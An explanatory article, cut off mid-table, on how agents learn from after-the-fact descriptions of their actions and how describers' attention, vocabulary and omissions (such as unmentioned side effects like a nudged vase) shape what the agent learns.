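# How describers' attention, vocabulary and disagreement shape what agents learn from descriptions of their actions

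## How does an agent learn from descriptions of what it has done?

Learning from descriptions trains robots and software agents to carry out requests in ordinary language. The agent acts first. A *describer* (many papers say "teacher"), who may be a person or another model, watches the agent and writes a sentence saying what it did. The agent then learns from this *description* paired with its actions, treating the description as a *request* that the actions fulfilled. The method is a form of *hindsight relabelling*, in which a training program replaces the agent's original request with one that fits what the agent did.

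Learning from descriptions is practical because most people can say what a robot has just done, while few can steer one or write a numerical measure of its success. But an agent trained this way learns its language from what describers say, and describers notice some things more than others, know only certain words, and disagree with one another.

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a simulated house. An agent that did not yet understand English was asked to enter and go left, walk down the hall, turn right at its end and stop outside the bathroom door. It wandered far from the goal. A describer accurately described its path in a sentence that began "Walk through the living room and turn left" and ended with a doorway near a pool table. The agent then adjusted its parameters so that, if it ever received that sentence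 as a request from the same starting point, it would be more likely to take the path it had just taken. Although the update did not concern the bathroom, after a number of such episodes the agent's path for the original request ran closer to the right one. Descriptions can help with other requests because the same phrases recur. An agent that fails to "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and reads that it turned right and walked to the bedroom still learns something about turning right.

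Rewards and demonstrations are more common training signals than descriptions. In reinforcement learning, the teacher gives a reward, which for the wandering agent would have been a low number, with no hint of what any word meant. In imitation learning, the teacher demonstrates the correct route in the agent's own actions, and so has to know how to control the agent. Nguyen and colleagues judge that demonstrations require the most from the teacher and the least from the agent, and that rewards require the most from the agent. Descriptions require more from the agent than demonstrations but less than rewards, and they require no new skill from the teacher. They also don't include a judgment of how well the agent did. If the agent knocks over a vase on its way and the describer doesn't mention it, the agent has no other signal to learn about it from.

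### The protocol and the algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues call their protocol ILIAD, after the title of the paper. Each episode starts with a task, which consists of a start state s₁, a request and a reward function. The agent sees the start state and the request but never the reward function, which is used only for evaluation. The agent's attempt is called an *execution*, written e, and includes the full sequence of states and actions. The describer then draws a description d from the *describer distribution* P_T(d|e), the probability that the describer says d after seeing e. This distribution is fixed, so the describer in this protocol does not tire or change its wording as the agent improves.

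ILIAD leaves open how the agent should choose what to try, and how it should learn from the answer. ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner), the algorithm in the same paper, settles both. It repeats five steps:

1. Sample an execution. A share λ of the sampling comes from an exploratory policy that ignores the request, and the rest from the agent's current policy, which tries to follow it.
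2. Obtain a description d from P_T(d|e).
3. Store the pair (e, d).
4. Fit the policy by maximum likelihood. The policy π_θ(a|s,d) gives the probability of action a in state s under request d, and the fit picks the parameters θ that maximise the sum of log π_θ(a|s,d) over the stored pairs. In other words, it makes the recorded actions as probable as possible given their descriptions.
5. Reduce λ, so that exploratory executions gradually give way to the agent's own attempts.

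The exploratory policy needs no language. In the navigation experiments, it sampled random shortest paths through the building. Without this policy (λ at zero), the success rate on validation tasks was 0.0% in navigation and 0.2% in a word-editing task. With exploratory executions alone, these rates were 29.4% and 55.7%, and with an even mixture they were 32.0% and 88.0%. Nguyen and colleagues skipped the fifth step in their main runs and held λ at 0.5. When they did reduce λ, the agents generally needed fewer episodes and finished at about the same level.

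These figures matter beyond tuning because the describer can only describe what the agent does, which depends increasingly on what earlier descriptions have taught it. If neither policy produces a behaviour, even an attentive describer cannot describe it.

### Where the describer enters

What the agent needs in the end is the probability of an execution given a start state and a request. Bayes' rule splits this into two factors:

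P⋆(e|s₁,d) ∝ P⋆(e|s₁) · P⋆(d|e) ≈ P⋆(e|s₁) · P_T(d|e)

The star marks quantities from an ideal world, where an optimal agent answers the requests that people really make. P⋆(e|s₁) is how often that agent would carry out e across all requests. P⋆(d|e) is the probability that d was the request, given that the optimal agent carried out e. The learning agent has no access to P⋆(d|e), so the approximation (≈) replaces it with the describer's own distribution.

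To see the effect of the substitution, suppose that two routes lead to a kitchen, one through the hall and one through the garden, and that they are equally common and equally good. The describer says "walk to the kitchen" after 80% of the walks through the hall but after only 40% of the walks through the garden, where the describer often talks about the flowers instead. An agent that has learned these frequencies perfectly and is then asked to "walk to the kitchen" will go through the hall with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, even though nobody has expressed a preference for the hall.

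Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the describer to be *consistent*, meaning that P_T(d|e) should be close to P⋆(d|e), so that a description of an execution is also a likely request for it. This is stricter than requiring truthfulness, because every sentence in the kitchen case could be true and the describer could still be inconsistent. The describer also has to use each sentence about as often as people who wanted that behaviour would use it to ask for it, and people may well choose different words to narrate a walk than to request one.

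In a follow-up, *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) score a response by the probability that the describer, on seeing it, would give the original request as its description. By that measure the hall scores 0.8 and the garden 0.4, so the ideal agent would always take the hall. Scores of this kind can't reveal the describer's habit, because they make it part of the definition of good behaviour.

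### What Theorem 1 proves

If the describer is perfectly consistent, there is a proof that learning of this kind works. Theorem 1 of Nguyen and colleagues concerns a variant of ADEL that collects a fresh batch of pairs in each epoch and updates the policy once at the end. Write Pₙ(e|s₁) for the mix of executions that the agent produces in epoch n. Then for any number of epochs t and any start state s₁,

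‖P⋆(e|s₁) − (1/t) Σₙ Pₙ(e|s₁)‖₂ ≤ (1/σ_min(s₁)) · √(2 ln|A| / t)

The agent's average behaviour over the epochs approaches the ideal mix P⋆(e|s₁), the factor that was missing from Bayes' rule. The error is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of epochs, and this bound depends on the number of available actions, |A|, only through its logarithm. Once the agent has the ideal mix, a further round of fitting on descriptions gives it a near-optimal policy.

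The result depends on strong assumptions. Each task lasts one step, so an execution is a start state and a single action (a route the agent plans entirely in advance can count as one action). The describer is perfectly consistent. The policy must be able to represent the best fit in every epoch, and the fitting must find it, which in the proof means unlimited data per epoch. The form of the bound above also assumes that the agent starts by choosing among all actions with equal probability, and σ_min(s₁) must be greater than zero.

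This last quantity, σ_min, measures how well descriptions tell executions apart. It is the smallest singular value of a table with a column for each action available in s₁ and a row for each possible description, where each cell holds the probability of that description after that action. Two different mixtures of actions usually lead to different mixtures of descriptions, and σ_min is a lower bound on the ratio of the difference in descriptions to the difference in actions. If two actions have identical columns, σ_min is zero, and swapping one action for the other would not change the distribution of descriptions. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses a similar condition for agents that see only signals of a hidden state, and gives it the same interpretation, as a guarantee that enough samples will separate any two mixtures of states.

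Suppose there are two actions, each with its own sentence, and the describer uses the right sentence 90% of the time. Then σ_min is 0.8, and the bound falls to 0.1 after about 217 epochs. If the describer uses the right sentence only 55% of the time, σ_min is 0.1 and the bound takes about 13,900 epochs to fall that far. A describer who rarely mentions the only difference between two actions lowers σ_min in the same way.

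The condition also requires a vocabulary with at least as many possible descriptions as there are actions. With fewer, there are always different mixtures of actions that produce the same mix of descriptions, and the proof fails. If each whole route through a house counts as one action, the vocabulary must allow at least as many sentences as there are routes.

The theorem's proof shows the dependence on language even more clearly. In each epoch, the gap between the agent's mix of executions and the ideal one shrinks by at least the remaining gap between the descriptions it elicits and the requests people make. Both gaps are measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Once the descriptions match the requests, the proof guarantees no further progress, and only the condition on σ_min ensures that the agent's behaviour also matches the ideal.

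Theorem 1 is stated in epochs and does not give the number of descriptions an agent needs. Misra and colleagues, who call the earlier analysis asymptotic, show that this number can be very large. They construct a world with K possible responses and only two sentences. The describer picks either sentence with equal probability after every response except one, after which it slightly favours the first sentence. An agent can find that response only by trying the responses over and over. For any algorithm, the expected regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible score over T rounds, grows at least in proportion to √(KT). If the responses are paths through a building, K is so large that learning this way is infeasible.

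Stronger assumptions about the describer can avoid this problem. If the probability of each description depends on the response only through a modest number of features that the agent already knows, the regret of Misra and colleagues' LORIL algorithm grows with √T and the number of features, but not with the number of responses. In a picture-selection task that broke this assumption, LORIL still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method. That is encouraging, but the sentences in that task came from templates, so they were more regular than sentences people would write.

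### Two experiments without a human describer

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In navigation, the agent moves through photographs of real buildings and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. In word editing, it receives a word and a request such as "replace all n with c" and must write a regular expression, a short piece of code that performs the edit. All agents started from random parameters, and the figures are averages over five runs. The last column gives the number of training episodes needed to reach a validation success rate of 30% in navigation and 85% in word editing.

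| Task | Training signal | Test success | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Demonstration | 32.0% | 45,000 |
| Navigation | Description (ADEL) | 31.9% | 406,000 |
| Navigation | Reward (success or failure) | 20.5% | never reached |
| Word editing | Demonstration | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Word editing | Description (ADEL) | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Word editing | Reward (success or failure) | 0.0% | never reached |

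Learning from descriptions thus matched learning from demonstrations in navigation and came within four points of it in word editing, but took roughly five to nine times as many episodes. The gap in navigation was wider on the validation tasks, at 32.2% with descriptions against 35.6% with demonstrations. In word editing, the agent trained on rewards never learned to write a valid expression.

Navigation agents have improved a great deal since. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, to describe the agent's own detours. This raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6% on a harder version of the task, with continuous movement. The agent also receives the correct action at every step, so the result shows that descriptions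 help, but not how much they would help alone.

Nguyen and colleagues used a simulated describer in their experiments because they considered human teachers too expensive and the results too hard to reproduce. What the results can show depends on how they built it. They trained a model to produce a request from an execution, using requests that people had written for correct executions. For each of the agent's attempts, this model proposed several candidate sentences. A second model then carried out each candidate, and the simulation kept only those that led to something close to the agent's actual execution. The agent received one of these at random, or sometimes an empty string. When the agent's attempt was close to the correct execution, it instead received one of the original human requests.

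Each of these choices favours the agent. A describer that learns from requests will word its descriptions roughly as people word requests, so the experiments barely test the case where people describe in one way and ask in another. The filter removes descriptions too vague or misleading for the path to be recovered from them, and people don't filter their own speech this way. When the agent nearly succeeds, the description depends on the reference path for the task, although P_T(d|e) formally depends only on the execution. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn from good descriptions, but not that it can learn from the descriptions people actually give.

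The human sentences were more varied than the simulation built on them. The navigation sentences come from *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017), for which over 400 crowd workers wrote directions, three for each path, "so that a smart robot can find the goal location". The workers knew that the robot need not follow the exact path, so they had no reason to record every turn. Anderson and colleagues note that the level of abstraction varies widely. For one path, one worker named office 359 as the destination and another mentioned only the first room on the left. The word-editing sentences come from *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017), for which workers saw words before and after a hidden rule had changed them and wrote down their best guess at the rule. This is closer to real description after the fact, but Nguyen and colleagues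 removed the sentences that did not match the hidden rule before using the data.

Even a careful describer can give a description that doesn't match the agent's code. Suppose the agent writes an expression that replaces every n with c, turning "embolden" into "emboldec". The describer, who sees the two words but not the code, may reasonably say "replace the last letter with c". Stored as a training pair, this description teaches the agent to answer a request about last letters with code that looks for the letter n. Nguyen and colleagues addressed the problem by showing the describer five pairs of words at a time. If "now" has become "cow", the rule cannot be about last letters. In the terms of Theorem 1, a single pair of words can leave two expressions with the same column in the table, and further pairs can separate them. This works only to the extent that the examples include words on which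 the possible rules give different results. For "flanneling" turned into "glanneling", one of the simulated describer's outputs was to change the first letter to g, but on that pair alone a rule that turns every f into g would fit just as well.

Recent systems more often use a model to write the descriptions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and a request into robot actions, and trains it on the tasks that its failed attempts did accomplish. In *AgentHER* (2026), one language model writes a new request that a finished attempt satisfies, and a second model checks it, though models have their own biases.

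### Three habits of describers

The "emboldec" describer lacked information. Even people who see everything give descriptions that depart from the ideal distribution P⋆(d|e), and three of their habits lead to different kinds of error in the agent.

One habit is selective attention. *Salience* is how strongly a feature of an event draws the describer's attention, which leads them to mention it. The *mention rate* m of a particular effect of the agent's actions is the probability that the describer mentions the effect when it has occurred. A low m is most worrying for *side effects*, changes that the agent causes but the requester did not ask for, such as the broken vase. Over many descriptions, omissions produce *reporting bias*, the gap between how often something occurs and how often people say it occurs.

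Describers also have a limited or idiosyncratic vocabulary. A *merged label* is one word or sentence for behaviours that should be distinguished, such as "put the cup down" for both placing and dropping it. A *split label* is several words or sentences for one behaviour, so the agent has to learn that "bin it" and "throw it away" mean the same thing.

Finally, describers disagree. ILIAD has a single distribution P_T(d|e), but when several people write the descriptions, that distribution is an average of theirs, weighted by how much each person writes. ADEL stores the execution and the sentence without recording who wrote it. If one describer calls a movement "careful" and another calls it "slow", the agent cannot tell whether the two words reflect different describers or different movements.

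## What do people mention, and what do they leave out, when they describe an event?

If a robot knocks over a vase and the description doesn't mention it, the describer may have missed the fall, or may have seen it and thought it not worth saying. The mention rate m combines the two possibilities:

m = P(noticed) × P(mentioned | noticed)

The training data look the same whether a describer missed a spill or thought it too obvious to write down. A better camera angle can help only if the describer missed it, and asking for a longer description can help only if they saw it. The evidence on what people notice comes mostly from experiments in which they watch videos of other people. The evidence on what they mention comes from people describing short clips and pictures, and from counts of words in text. Applying any of this evidence to people who describe robots is an inference.

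### Events that people do not notice

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to see something unexpected but plainly visible while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 observers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and the other in black. Each observer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players and was in view for five seconds. When asked straight afterwards, 46% of observers said they had not noticed her.

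Half of the videos were made of separately filmed, see-through layers, which made the figures harder to follow. With ordinary video, 33% of observers missed the event. The share also depended on the observers' task, with 36% missing the event when they kept one count of passes and 55% when they counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of those watching the black team noticed it, against 27% of those watching the white team. A describer who follows a robot's gripper may likewise see what happens to things that look like the object it holds and miss what the elbow does.

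None of the 88 observers who missed the event remembered it when the experimenters asked about it by name. Simons and Chabris also recount earlier experiments by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which only 6 of 28 first-time observers who were busy with a task reported a woman with an umbrella, whereas people who simply watched the screen always noticed her. A describer falls somewhere between these groups, because nobody asks them to count anything, but the question "what did the robot do?" directs their attention to the robot's main activity.

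*Change blindness* is a related failure to notice a difference between one view and the next. In the studies that Simons and Chabris review, people looking at a photograph often failed to notice when two people in it swapped hats, or even heads, while the viewer's eyes were moving. Viewers also had great difficulty finding a change when an original and an altered picture alternated with a blank screen between them, though they found it faster if the changed object was of central interest. A describer who compares photographs of a room taken before and after the robot's attempt has much the same task.

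In one of these studies, people had seen more than they reported. A woman carrying a basketball asked passers-by for directions, and while they talked, a passing crowd secretly took the ball. Only a minority said that anything about her had changed, but when the experimenter asked about a basketball, most of the others remembered it and could describe its unusual colouring. Asking people about the gorilla never prompted such recall.

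A security-monitoring task is closer to a describer's work when the viewers have to talk while they watch. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to watch staged surveillance footage and describe aloud anything that might threaten security. About half were soldiers whose duties included monitoring such footage. In the foreground, four people argued, seemed to deal drugs and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version of the footage she put down a suspicious parcel, and in another she was dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder. In a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her found her.

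The researchers scored the spoken descriptions and a questionnaire the viewers filled in afterwards. Each received a strict score, which required a correct description of the woman, and a lenient score, which accepted any reference to a figure in the background. The table gives the share of viewers who reported her.

| Woman in the background | Any reference, questionnaire | Any reference, aloud | Correct, questionnaire | Correct, aloud |
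|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a parcel | 76% | 46% | 45% | 30% |
| Dressed as a pirate | 46% | 40% | 21% | 11% |

We can use these rates to roughly separate noticing from mentioning. In the parcel group, 76% of viewers could later report somebody in the background, but only 46% had mentioned her at the time. At least 30% of the group must therefore have noticed her without mentioning her, so at most 61% of those who noticed her mentioned her. For the pirate, the same calculation gives at most 87%. Fewer people noticed the pirate, but those who did were apparently more likely to mention what they saw. The comparison is tentative because the parcel group's questionnaire included an extra question about anything left at the scene, which may have jogged their memories. The difference between 46% and 40% in the spoken descriptions was also small enough to be due to chance.

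About 22% of viewers referred to the woman aloud without identifying her correctly, and on the questionnaire one viewer reported a man with a saxophone. In the training data of an agent that learns from descriptions, a report like that would be a false label rather than an omission.

Experience did not reliably help. The soldiers missed the woman about as often as the civilians did, and viewers of a 43-minute clip did about as well as viewers of a two-minute one. In three experiments with over 1,500 people in all, *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019) found that people who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared. Doubling or tripling its time on screen barely changed the chance that they would notice it. A puddle that stays on the floor for the rest of the video may therefore be not much easier to notice than one the robot wipes up at once.

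Rare events are also easier to miss, even for people who are looking for them. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which screeners missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If describers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of accidents as the agent gets better at avoiding them.

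These miss rates probably overstate how much a describer would miss when expecting a robot to make mistakes. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such experiments, people who suspect that something odd will happen set aside some attention to look for it. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) also reports newer evidence that people can have some awareness of an object they did not knowingly see. But a describer is unlikely to mention such an object in a written description unless asked about it.

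### Events that people notice and do not mention

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why people leave out what they know. His *maxim of quantity* (1975) holds that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Listeners fill in the rest from common knowledge. Someone who hears that a man watered his plants will assume he used a watering can, so the speaker doesn't need to mention it. An agent trained on descriptions has a record of its own actions, so it doesn't need to be told that it used a can either. But it can't learn to connect the words "watering can" with the object unless somebody mentions the can.

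Brown and Dell (1987) applied this reasoning to instruments. They proposed that speakers describing a stabbing are more likely to mention the weapon if it was an icepick than if it was a knife, because any listener would find the icepick harder to guess. They distinguished this general habit from adjusting to what a particular listener knows.

Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016), in *Are children flexible speakers?*, tested both kinds of adjustment with short videos. A man performed twelve everyday actions, using the usual instrument in some clips and an unusual one in others, such as a hat for watering plants. The 24 adults mentioned the unusual instrument 87% of the time and the usual one 22% of the time. Children aged four and five mentioned instruments far less often, but they also mentioned the unusual ones more (36%) than the usual ones (6%).

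Suppose a robot waters the plants 100 times, 80 times with a can and 20 times with a hat. If describers mentioned each instrument at the same rate as the adults did, they would mention the can about 18 times and the hat about 17 times. The hat would appear in nearly half of the sentences that name an instrument, although the robot used it for only a fifth of the waterings.

Adults also mentioned instruments more often when the listener could not see the video (64% of the time) than when the listener was watching too (47%). The intended listener is not obvious when someone describes a robot's actions. If it is the robot itself, the describer may assume that it already knows what it was holding, and say less.

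In a second experiment, 30 other adults saw pairs of pictures that differed only in the instrument, such as a woman sweeping with a broom and the same woman sweeping with a tree branch. They had to tell a listener what the woman in the circled picture was doing. They mentioned usual instruments 88% of the time and unusual ones 93%, a difference small enough to be chance, and what the listener could see no longer mattered. Adults evidently have the words for ordinary instruments and use them when the listener needs them to tell two events apart, but usually leave them out when there is only one event to describe.

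Lakusta and Landau (2005), in *Starting at the End*, found that people describing movement from one place to another regularly mentioned the goal, where the movement ended, but often omitted the source, where it began. The pattern also held for changes of possession, changes of state, and attaching and detaching things. It persisted when the researchers asked people to use a verb that favours either the goal or the source, such as "give" or "get". Do and colleagues (2022) list studies with similar results in Greek, Arabic, Japanese and English.

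Speakers may leave out the source partly because of attention or memory, not only because they consider it unnecessary. Do and colleagues note that goals may also be more prominent than sources in how people think about motion when they aren't speaking. The omission is sometimes harmless for an agent trained on descriptions. ADEL's policy already receives the current state, so "walk to the kitchen" needs no starting point. But if describers write "put the cup on the table" and never say which shelf it came from, the agent gets little practice with requests such as "take the cup from the top shelf".

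### Which objects get a place in the description

Even a describer who wants to be thorough has to leave things out. To study how people choose what to mention, Spain and Perona (2008), in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, had 25 people name ten objects in each of 97 photographs of everyday scenes. Together, the 25 people named dozens of objects per photograph, most of them only rarely. Any two people's lists for the same photograph shared about two thirds of their objects.

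Spain and Perona define an object's importance, π, as the probability that a viewer names it first. They model the rest of the list as draws from an urn that contains a ball for each object, with larger balls for more important objects. Nobody names an object twice, so each ball stays out once drawn. The probability that object i comes next is

π_i / (1 − the sum of π over the objects already named)

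In this model, how often describers mention a minor object depends heavily on the length of the description. Suppose an attempt has only three features worth naming, with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A describer who names one feature will choose the least important one 10% of the time, while a describer who names two will include it 29% of the time. These importances are invented, and it is an open question whether the model fits the parts of an event as it does objects in a photograph.

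The model failed on many photographs with a strong central object. In these, between 10% and 30% of viewers never named the object, although those who did named it early. Spain and Perona attribute this to some viewers finding the object so obvious that they moved straight on to other things. When they changed the model so that a viewer could silently discard the first ball, it fitted these photographs better. This resembles the omission of the watering can, except that here the viewers' only task was to list what they saw.

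Spain and Perona could also partly predict importance from the picture alone. They outlined the objects by hand and fitted a regression to measurements such as an object's position, its overlap with other objects, and how strongly its colours and edges stand out. Of 30 measurements, the first to enter the regression was distance from the centre of the image. If descriptions of robot videos work the same way, where the camera points will influence which words the robot learns. The regression had no information about what any object was. It gave a better list of important objects than visual prominence alone but a worse one than people did, and it underrated a fire hydrant that viewers considered important.

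In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg and colleagues (2012) predict what people will describe using meaning as well as size and location. They consider the kinds of object and scene, and how likely an object is to appear in that scene or with a given attribute. Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017) confirm that people mention visually salient objects earlier than others. This order matters most when the description is short.

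### Reporting bias in large collections of text

Over millions of sentences, these choices produce a distorted record of the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this distortion *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, which expands on points from Van Durme's doctoral thesis. They were concerned with programs that learn common sense by reading and treat a frequent statement as a sign of a frequent event.

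In about a trillion words of web text, how often people mention an event does not match how often it happens. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 and "hugged" 610,000. "Was late" is about fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". "Won the race" is six times as frequent as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

Their best check against real frequencies uses crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash by the number that happened gives about 7,300 mentions per plane crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the contrast between the figures is meaningful. Gaps this large are unlikely in descriptions of a robot, because thousands of people can write about the same plane crash, while a describer usually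 writes one sentence per attempt.

Gordon and Van Durme offer several hypotheses about why people mention some facts and omit others, which they illustrate with examples but don't test. They suggest that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence, so people don't say "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People report what they value even when it is unsurprising, so after a forest fire they will report the houses lost before the chipmunks. They leave out trivial facts even when those are unusual, such as a scratch on somebody's left arm. Some knowledge may never be stated in text, for instance that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour over time.

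### Over-reported and under-reported features

The table sorts the features of an event by how descriptions are likely to treat them. Some entries are based on experiments and others only on argument.

| Feature | Likely treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and end points | Over-reported | Experiments on event descriptions (Lakusta and Landau) |
| Surprises | Over-reported, if noticed | Experiment on instruments (Grigoroglou and Papafragou); word counts (Gordon and Van Durme) |
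| Agents | Probably over-reported | Inference from the naming of central objects in photographs (Spain and Perona) |
| Starting points | Under-reported | Experiments in several languages (Do and colleagues) |
| Manner | Under-reported when ordinary | Experiment on instruments; an inference for speed, force and care |
| Expected steps | Under-reported | Experiment on instruments; word counts |
| Gradual change | Probably under-reported | Inference from when people notice new objects (Wood and Simons) |
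| Things left undisturbed | Probably under-reported | Argument and examples (Gordon and Van Durme) |

The emphasis on agents probably does little harm when there is only one robot, because descriptions of its actions also serve as requests, and a request like "walk to the kitchen" doesn't name who walks. It could matter more when a person and a robot work together and the describer writes mostly about the person.

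An instrument is one part of how somebody does something, so the results for instruments may not extend to how fast or how gently a robot moves. A verb can convey manner without extra words. "Hammering a fence" implies a hammer, and Grigoroglou and Papafragou counted such verbs as mentions of the instrument. But no single verb conveys that the robot placed a glass slowly because the table was wet.

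The evidence for the entry on gradual change is weaker, because Wood and Simons tested objects that appeared on a screen, not slow changes. If people notice a new object either soon after it appears or not at all, they may miss a change that has no clear beginning. They might therefore not report a tap that a robot has left slightly open, though they would report a dropped plate.

Safe behaviour consists largely of leaving things undisturbed. When a robot carries a tray past a vase without touching it, avoiding the vase is worth learning, but a describer will probably write only that the robot carried the tray. People do mention that something was undamaged when they expected damage. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where the speaker mentions the unbroken glass because dropped glasses usually break. A describer may therefore praise a robot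 for narrowly missing the vase, but say nothing when it keeps a sensible distance.

### When salience helps

Describers are likely to mention some side effects. A broken vase is unusual, sudden and expensive, and people like to talk about such things. If the describer has no other task while watching and can see the vase clearly, the experiments on instruments suggest that they are more likely to mention the breakage than the routine steps around it. This is useful for an agent that is supposed to learn what "break" means, because breakages would otherwise be scarce in the data.

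That advantage shrinks when the describer is busy. In the surveillance experiment, 40% of viewers said something aloud about the woman in the background when she was dressed as a pirate, and 11% described her correctly. The 22% rate for ordinary instruments falls between these two percentages. The tasks were too different to compare closely, but most viewers did not mention the pirate even though she looked bizarre.

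Describers are unlikely to mention side effects they consider trivial, even those in full view. If a robot shifts a chair by a few centimetres, nobody will bother to write it down, although the chair's owner may be blind and rely on its position. What gets mentioned depends on what the describer thinks matters, which may differ from what matters to the people who live with the robot.

Repetition may also make an event less salient to describers. A describer has reason to mention a robot scraping the door frame the first time, but by the fiftieth time the scrape is expected and, under Grice's maxim, no longer needs saying. The describer distribution P_T(d|e) would then drift during training, whereas the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues assumes that it stays fixed. This is a prediction from how people treat expected events, not a finding from observing describers over repeated attempts.

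## What does the agent learn about an effect that is rarely mentioned?

Suppose people often ask a household robot to put a cup on a shelf that holds a vase. Early in training, the robot leaves the vase alone in 5 of every 9 successful attempts and nudges it in the other 4. Nobody who asks for the cup wants the vase to move. When the robot leaves the vase alone, the describer always writes "put the cup on the shelf". When the robot nudges it, the describer writes "put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase" with probability m, the mention rate, and otherwise writes only "put the cup on the shelf". Let m be 0.1, which is close to the 11% of viewers who correctly described the pirate aloud in the surveillance experiment.

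These numbers are invented. The results that follow are calculated from them, based on the learning rule of Nguyen and colleagues, and do not come from an experiment with a robot or human describers.

### One round of training

Suppose the robot succeeds in 900 attempts and nudges the vase in 400 of them. The describer mentions the nudge in 40 attempts and describes the other 860 only as "put the cup on the shelf". Of those 860 examples, 360 include a nudge. If the agent fits them exactly, it will nudge the vase 42% of the time when somebody asks it to put the cup on the shelf.

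In general, if q is the share of successful attempts that include a nudge, the share among those with the plain sentence is

q(1 − m) / ((1 − q) + q(1 − m))

This share would be 44% if describers never mentioned nudges, so mentioning one nudge in ten lowers it by less than three percentage points. Mentioning half of them still leaves it at 29%. Describers have to mention more than 93% of nudges to bring the share below 5%, and almost 99% to bring it below 1%. These thresholds are high because every unmentioned nudge counts as a correct way to carry out the request.

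After a single round, the share depends at least as much on what the robot tends to do as on what the describer tends to say. If the robot nudged the vase in only one attempt in 20, the share would be 5% even if the describer never mentioned it. But nothing in particular makes an agent careful while it is still exploring. In the navigation experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the exploratory policy took shortest paths, and a robot arm that did the same may well hit a vase.

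The agent still learns from the 40 mentioned nudges what to do if somebody asks it to nudge the vase. It can therefore follow that request correctly and yet nudge the vase in 42% of the attempts where nobody asked it to.

### Repeated training

The proof of Theorem 1 includes an exact rule for how the agent's behaviour changes between rounds, which holds if each round uses only fresh attempts and the agent fits them exactly. For a single request, the rule multiplies each action's current probability by the probability that the describer would use the requested sentence for that action, then rescales the results to sum to one.

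In the example, the rule multiplies the probability of leaving the vase alone by 1 and the probability of nudging it by 1 − m. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a nudge by 1 − m. The odds start at 4 to 5, or 0.8. With m at 0.1, they fall to about 0.28 after ten rounds, a share of 22%.

| Mention rate m | Nudges after 1 round | Nudges after 10 rounds | Rounds until below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
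| 0 | 44% | 44% | never |
| 0.01 | 44% | 42% | 271 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 22% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 29% | under 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7% | under 0.1% | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Repetition can make up for a low mention rate, but not for a rate of zero. If the describer never mentions the nudge, the odds are the same after a thousand rounds as after one.

The improvement also depends on discarding old data. ADEL refits the policy to all the pairs it has stored, so the early attempts, with their many unmentioned nudges, still count as good examples. If all rounds are the same size, the share of nudges after ten rounds is 37% instead of 22%. The code that Nguyen and colleagues ran in their experiments instead takes a small gradient step on each new description, so old descriptions have less influence as new ones arrive. But a small step also falls far short of the exact fit assumed in the table.

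Exploration can stop the improvement. Suppose that half of the attempts in each round come from an exploratory policy that never learns and nudges the vase in 4 attempts out of 9. Even if the agent discards old data, the share of nudges in its own behaviour then levels off at about 39%. Nguyen and colleagues also used exploratory attempts half the time in their main runs. The lowest share of exploration they tried was a tenth, and by the same calculation nudges would then level off at about 24%.

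### Slow learning and wrong learning

If the robot's whole movement counts as a single action, the example meets the conditions of Theorem 1 for any m above zero. The theorem requires descriptions to match people's requests, but only for what an ideal agent would do. Nobody requests a nudge, so an ideal agent would never produce one, and the describer can leave out 90% of the nudges without violating this condition. The agent eventually stops nudging the vase, and the low mention rate only delays this.

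How long the delay can last depends on σ_min, the smallest singular value of the table of descriptions. In the example, the table has two columns and two rows:

| | Vase left alone | Vase nudged |
|---|---|---|
| "put the cup on the shelf" | 1 | 1 − m |
| "put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase" | 0 | m |

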